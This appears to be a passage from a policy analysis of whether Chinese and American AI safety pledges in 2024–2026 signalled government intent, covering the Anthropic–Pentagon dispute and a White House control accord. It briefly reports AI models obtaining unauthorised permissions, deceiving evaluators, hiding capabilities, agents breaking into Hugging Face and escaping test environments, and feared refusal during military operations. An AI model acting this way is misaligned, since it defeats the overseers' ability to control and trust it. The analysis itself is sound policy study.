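Each of the Chinese-organised pledges on AI safety and agents followed official texts on the same subject. The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Communist Party's call for a system to supervise AI safety both preceded the December 2024 pledge. In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. TC260, an official standards committee, then published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The framework calls for a "people-centered" approach and "AI for good", and the preamble to the companies' pledge ends with the same two phrases.

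The steps followed one another even more closely in 2026. After the ministries' document on agents in May, the Cyberspace Administration launched an international initiative in July on mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability among agents, IANS reported. The same month, China released seven national standards on connecting agents and issued more than 2,000 digital identity codes for them, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). The companies launched their convention in November at a forum with nearly the same title as the July initiative, and the convention's first three measures cover the initiative's three themes.

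The government went further than the companies on frontier risk. The AI safety governance framework of 14 September 2026, which the standards committee prepared under the Cyberspace Administration, warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. The Wuzhen convention, issued seven weeks later, attributes loss of control to technical defects and outside attacks. A foreign reader looking for signs that China takes deceptive AI seriously would have found better evidence in the official framework.

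But the framework does not oblige anyone to act on these warnings. According to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, and China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. Companies also have some influence over such documents. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chinese businesses helped develop the previous version. An official text and an industry pledge can therefore share language because some of the same people worked on both.

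Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for human control of AI and international coordination. Premier Li Qiang argued at the July 2025 conference that humans should always control AI, and Concordia found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. That November in Shenzhen, he appealed to Trump for coordination and human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account included no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

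Xi's statement has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a company pledge. He undoubtedly speaks for China, and he addressed the other government directly. But he promised nothing that Washington could check, and a leader who intended to race could have said the same thing, especially while the American president was publicly opposing global rules. Beijing also has other aims in these speeches. HK01 reported that Li, speaking at Wuzhen the day before the companies launched their convention, spent part of his address criticising broad national security claims and a "digital iron curtain", presumably referring to American technology restrictions.

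### What the pledges added

An observer who has already read the official documents should ask how much more likely a pledge was, given their contents, under a government that wanted limits than under one that did not. For the Wuzhen convention, the difference must have been tiny, because an industry text was almost certain to appear once several ministries had called for self-discipline. If the probability of such a text was 0.95 under a government that wanted limits and 0.90 under one that did not, an observer's estimate that the government wanted limits would rise from 0.30 to 0.31.

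Foreigners could learn somewhat more from the December 2024 commitments. Earlier official texts had addressed governments, companies and researchers in general terms. The commitments listed companies by name, including DeepSeek a few weeks before most foreigners had heard of it, and included a promise to test models before release. They also came from an alliance whose earlier pledges had preceded regulation. Singer reports that the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and January 2023 respectively.

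If the same pattern held, binding rules on frontier safety would follow the December 2024 pledge between late 2026 and 2028. None had appeared by the end of November 2026. The pattern is based on very few cases, and nobody seems to have counted the alliance pledges that led to nothing. Such rules would show that Beijing was willing to restrain its own companies, which is related to accepting mutual limits but not the same thing.

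The most informative feature of the Chinese texts may be their lack of red lines. The academy's staff had the Seoul commitments as a model and copied much of their substance, but left the red lines out. This suggests that the ministry did not want its companies to promise to stop, though a government that would accept mutual limits could also have held such a promise back, since a company that commits first gives away something Beijing could have traded for an American concession. If a government that prefers restraint would omit the red lines with probability 0.7 and one that prefers to race would do so with probability 0.9, the omission lowers an estimated 0.30 probability that Beijing prefers restraint only to 0.25.

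## American AI pledges and what Washington did about them

The bodies that organise Chinese AI pledges are close to the state, and Chinese companies rarely contradict their government in public, but American companies do. In 2026 Washington also responded to them in very different ways, so an observer can compare what the American companies wanted with what their government did.

American companies had made earlier promises to a more sympathetic government. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October, President Biden used the Defense Production Act,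 a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety test results with the government, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Several of the same companies signed the Seoul commitments, with their red lines, in May 2024. A rival who took the 2023 promises as a sign of what Washington wanted would have been right for about eighteen months, until President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

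### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

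On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to drop the restrictions. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

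Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from another supplier. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply the computing power Anthropic runs on, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, might have put the company out of business. The best reason to call the episode a punishment is that the government did far more than changing suppliers required.

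Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had wanted to make a "public example" of the company. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off Claude once the military had installed it.

However, the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions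 at one agency, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe. Lin had found such an incident unremarkable because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

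In late November, Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures, but the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the same court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

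The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, which is what a foreign analyst would most want to know. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court thought they were reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its advocacy on AI safety.

Under either explanation, the dispute is weak evidence about whether Washington would accept mutual limits on developing AI, because it was about how the military could use a finished model. Anthropic had not offered to train its models more slowly. A government that was ready to sign an agreement with China on large training runs might still refuse to let a supplier decide what its army does. In the earlier example, seeing a government punish restraint lowered the estimated probability that it preferred restraint from 0.30 to 0.07. If a government that preferred restraint would have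 punished Anthropic with probability 0.25, and one that preferred to race with probability 0.30, the same estimate would fall only to 0.26.

Officials also seem to have objected less to the limits than to a company setting them. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, and claimed that the deal also ruled out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). As Endrias and Rozenshtein noted, OpenAI's contract might in practice allow any lawful use, which would leave the final say with the government. As Bessent described it, the November understanding with Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions is also close to one of the two limits for which the administration had punished Anthropic.

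American officials did not all treat Anthropic as an enemy, either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said they were "very close". In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Yet on 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that it did not allow battlefield management or weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two in the court record. An analyst in Beijing who saw only one of these statements could have reached very different conclusions about the relationship, depending on which one it was.

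### Calls to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to jointly slow or pause the training of their most advanced models. The pause would need verification, and well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. In practice that meant China would have to take part, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

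Anthropic's proposal gave Washington a good chance to find out, without committing itself, whether Beijing was interested in mutual limits. An official could have called the idea interesting and waited for a reply, but the administration gave it no official support, as Fudan University noted. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Anthropic was trying to get the government to protect its market position. Two days before the proposal, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for early government access to advanced models and rejected any requirement for a licence before release.

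In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to help "pace" the industry. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that they signed it shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter came from employees, so it did not commit their companies to anything.

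In a cable of 16 July, which Reuters obtained, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products as the best available and to discourage other countries from building their own from scratch. The cable predates the letter, so it was not a response to it. But Rubio was instructing his own staff, not trying to impress a foreign government, so the cable is closer to one of Jervis's indices than a speech would be. It suggests that the government was thinking about market share.

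Amodei returned to the subject on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

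Trump disagreed. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

The government therefore tolerated the calls without endorsing them. No official is known to have punished the employees or Amodei for making them, and Amodei was at the White House before the month ended. His company's warnings did cause it some trouble at home. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the company's case. But the think tank was a private organisation, and the lawsuit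 had begun for other reasons.

This toleration is weak evidence that Washington wanted restraint, because the calls did not slow AI development. Anthropic's June proposal depended on other laboratories joining, and in September the company committed only to letting in evaluators. Even a government that wanted to race could ignore both. It would have faced a harder choice if Anthropic had announced that it would not train a larger model for a year, whatever its competitors did.

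Meanwhile, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concluded from the episode that nobody had clear authority to decide when such a model was safe to release, and that officials, laboratories and cloud companies had improvised. Officials were evidently willing to restrict a model over a specific security problem while opposing a general slowdown, a difference that foreign observers will miss if they ask only whether Washington "wants restraint".

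### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September was the American pledge that the government supported most openly. Its full title can be translated from the Chinese reports as "White House Super Intelligence Accord: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibility". CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, described four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

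- internal controls and monitoring, to stop models from breaking into or reaching computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that keeps these controls working and fixes problems
- an independent outside reviewer that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects every problem found

Companies are also to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to work out common standards. Amodei and five other executives signed the accord, as did Trump, who published it on his social media platform.

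As head of state, Trump could have bound the United States with a clear public declaration. But the duties CCTV lists all fall on companies, and the accord provides for no penalties or government enforcement, so even a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

Suppose a new model can escape from its isolated test environment. Under the accord, the company's staff should detect this during testing, an outside reviewer should check their work, and the board committee should make sure they fix the fault, which may take some weeks. But none of the four layers requires the company to stop training its next model in the meantime, or sets a level of ability at which it would have to stop. The Seoul commitments at least included red lines. Anthropic's June proposal would have gone much further by stopping work on more capable models even at companies with excellent controls.

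Internal controls could even help a government that wants to race. Several months of reports about escaped AI agents had made the laboratories look careless, and another serious incident might have brought strict laws or driven away customers. A government that wanted them to race would therefore have good reason to ask them to prevent one. If a government that preferred restraint would have co-signed such an accord with probability 0.8, and one that preferred racing with probability 0.7, a co-signature would raise an observer's estimate that Washington preferred restraint from 0.30 to 0.33.

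### What a rival could have predicted

Seven weeks later, on 19 November, Trump spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of super intelligence, or anything else that might control or restrain it. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling.

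Trump's words were cheap talk, and a president who wanted a deal with China might say such things to keep his supporters happy while officials negotiated. But Trump decides American policy, and he was speaking on the exact subject that a rival wants to know about. If a president who prefers restraint would have spoken like this with probability 0.4 and one who prefers a race with probability 0.9, the estimated probability that Trump prefers restraint would fall from 0.33 to 0.18. That drop would be several times larger than the small gain from the accord.

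The table compares what a rival might have expected after each episode with what the American government then did.

| Episode | What a rival might have expected | What followed by late November |
|---|---|---|
| The punishment of Anthropic, from February | Washington will resist limits on AI, above all in the military | The Pentagon kept fighting in court, but officials restricted Fable 5, and Trump reportedly agreed to human involvement in military decisions |
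| The calls to slow down, June to September, if they spoke for Washington | Washington will slow its companies or propose a joint slowdown | Trump rejected brakes and then global regulation |
| Trump's rejection of brakes, September | Washington will not slow its companies or accept foreign rules | Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen |
| The accord, as a sign of openness to mutual limits | Washington will become more willing to discuss binding limits | Trump rejected global regulation |
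| The accord, taken literally | Washington will support voluntary controls and nothing stronger | Policy stayed much the same |

Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run three of the leading American laboratories, all spoke in favour of pacing. Anyone who took this as a sign of what Washington wanted would have been proved wrong within days. Trump's rejection of brakes in September was the best guide to what he said in Shenzhen in November, and the company pledges did not help predict it.

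Of the documents companies signed, the accord predicted policy best when read literally. The companies promised controls but did not promise to slow down, and the administration took the same position. The lack of a promise to slow down offers some information about policy, as does the lack of red lines in the Chinese commitments.

The punishment of Anthropic was a less reliable guide to the government's intentions than the formal model suggested. It correctly indicated that the Pentagon would not let a company restrict the military. But an analyst who concluded from it that the whole government opposed every limit on AI would not have foreseen the Fable 5 restriction, the accord or the November understanding with Xi. The model assumes a government has one preference, but here the Pentagon, the White House and the Treasury seem to have wanted different things.

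In the Shenzhen speech, Trump rejected global regulation, which would presumably involve an international body or a treaty with many members. He did not reject arrangements between Washington and Beijing, and his government had set up an official dialogue on AI with China two months earlier. A rival could consistently believe that he would refuse a world AI agency but agree to warn China about a serious accident. The episodes are also few, and all come from one year under one unusually talkative president, so they are weak evidence of how well American pledges and policies will match in future.

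### How Chinese observers read them

CCTV's headline on the accord said that several American technology companies had signed an AI safety "self-discipline" agreement. Chinese industry bodies use the same word, *zilü* (自律), for their own pledges, including the Wuzhen convention five weeks later. The report mentioned Trump's signature and American media's observation that the promises were voluntary and the accord had no enforcement mechanism. CCTV presented the promises as the companies' own, made with the president's approval, and gave viewers no reason to think that Washington was offering China anything.

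Chinese commentators have been harsher about Anthropic. On 14 May the company published a policy paper urging Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, called the policy paper closer to lobbying than research. The article accused Anthropic of disparaging Chinese companies to make itself look better, using political power to weaken competitors, and seeking sales abroad. It attributed these aims to the high price of Anthropic's models, which it said cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's.

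This is the reverse of a proxy signal, because the newspaper saw a company trying to get the government to adopt its wishes. The policy paper made Anthropic's later pledges harder to believe in China, although it was not itself a pledge of restraint. Three weeks after asking Washington to slow down Chinese AI, Anthropic asked laboratories everywhere to consider slowing down together. A Chinese reader could easily suspect that both requests had the same purpose.

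Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market flotation three days before its June proposal. Fudan University considered the timing important, arguing that a reputation for safety was the company's main selling point and that evidence of rapidly improving AI promoted its abilities to investors as well as supporting its warnings. Fudan also noted that Anthropic released new models within a week of calling for a slowdown. Even the quarrel with the Pentagon seemed to Fudan to be part of the company's public image, although Anthropic said the dispute would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. That cost did not make the signal credible to Fudan, which saw a possible commercial reason for paying it.

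Some of this scepticism is also common in America. Fudan University quoted Altman calling Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and an analyst who asked whether the company wanted to keep its competitors where they were. Foreign observers can read what an American company's rivals and critics say about its motives, which gives them many reasons to discount its pledges.

Chinese developers also had commercial interests at stake. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected Amodei's call for pacing and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. Chinese developers released 16 models in one month around that time. DeepSeek gives its models away for others to download and modify, so a slowdown organised by companies that sell access to closed models might well hurt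 it. The engineer talked about what American companies wanted and doesn't seem to have discussed whether Washington might want a slowdown too.

Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed responses to the punishment of Anthropic in Chinese official, semi-official and social media. Many writers enjoyed seeing a company that had warned Washington about China become a national security risk itself. Several also argued that American companies may choose whether to work with the military but cannot dictate how it uses their technology, and that government priorities will always override company ethics. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

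Chinese commentators used the punishment as evidence about Washington and the pledges as evidence about the companies. If Chinese officials think the same way, they see American companies' models as threatening because Washington has power over the companies, but they don't give the companies' promises the extra weight that a message from the state would have.

The Cairo Review also warned that when American companies argue both that AI is catastrophically dangerous and that the United States must stay well ahead, Beijing may come to see every safety standard as a way of excluding China. The *Science and Technology Daily* article came fairly close to this view, though it blamed Anthropic's commercial anxiety more than any plan in Washington.

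These sources are public and partly meant to persuade. The Atlantic Council pointed out that portraying American AI governance as chaotic suits Beijing. Analysts in Chinese ministries may have reached other conclusions in private. But none of the writers seems to have taken a company's call for restraint as a message from the White House. They mostly took the companies to be speaking for themselves, sometimes partly as a strategy against China.

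Chinese officials have good grounds for doubting that American companies' pledges reflect Washington's intentions. Anthropic's June proposal and Amodei's essay both appeared without visible encouragement from the government, and the president openly disagreed. In the model of deniable pledges, a pledge's value as a signal depends on how often companies would speak up unprompted. A Chinese official who thought that American companies would call for restraint nine times in ten, whatever Washington wanted, would raise an estimate of the probability that Washington wanted restraint from 0.30 to only 0.32 after reading such a call. If an American government wanted to send Beijing a message of restraint through a company, it would probably need another way to show that the message was its own.
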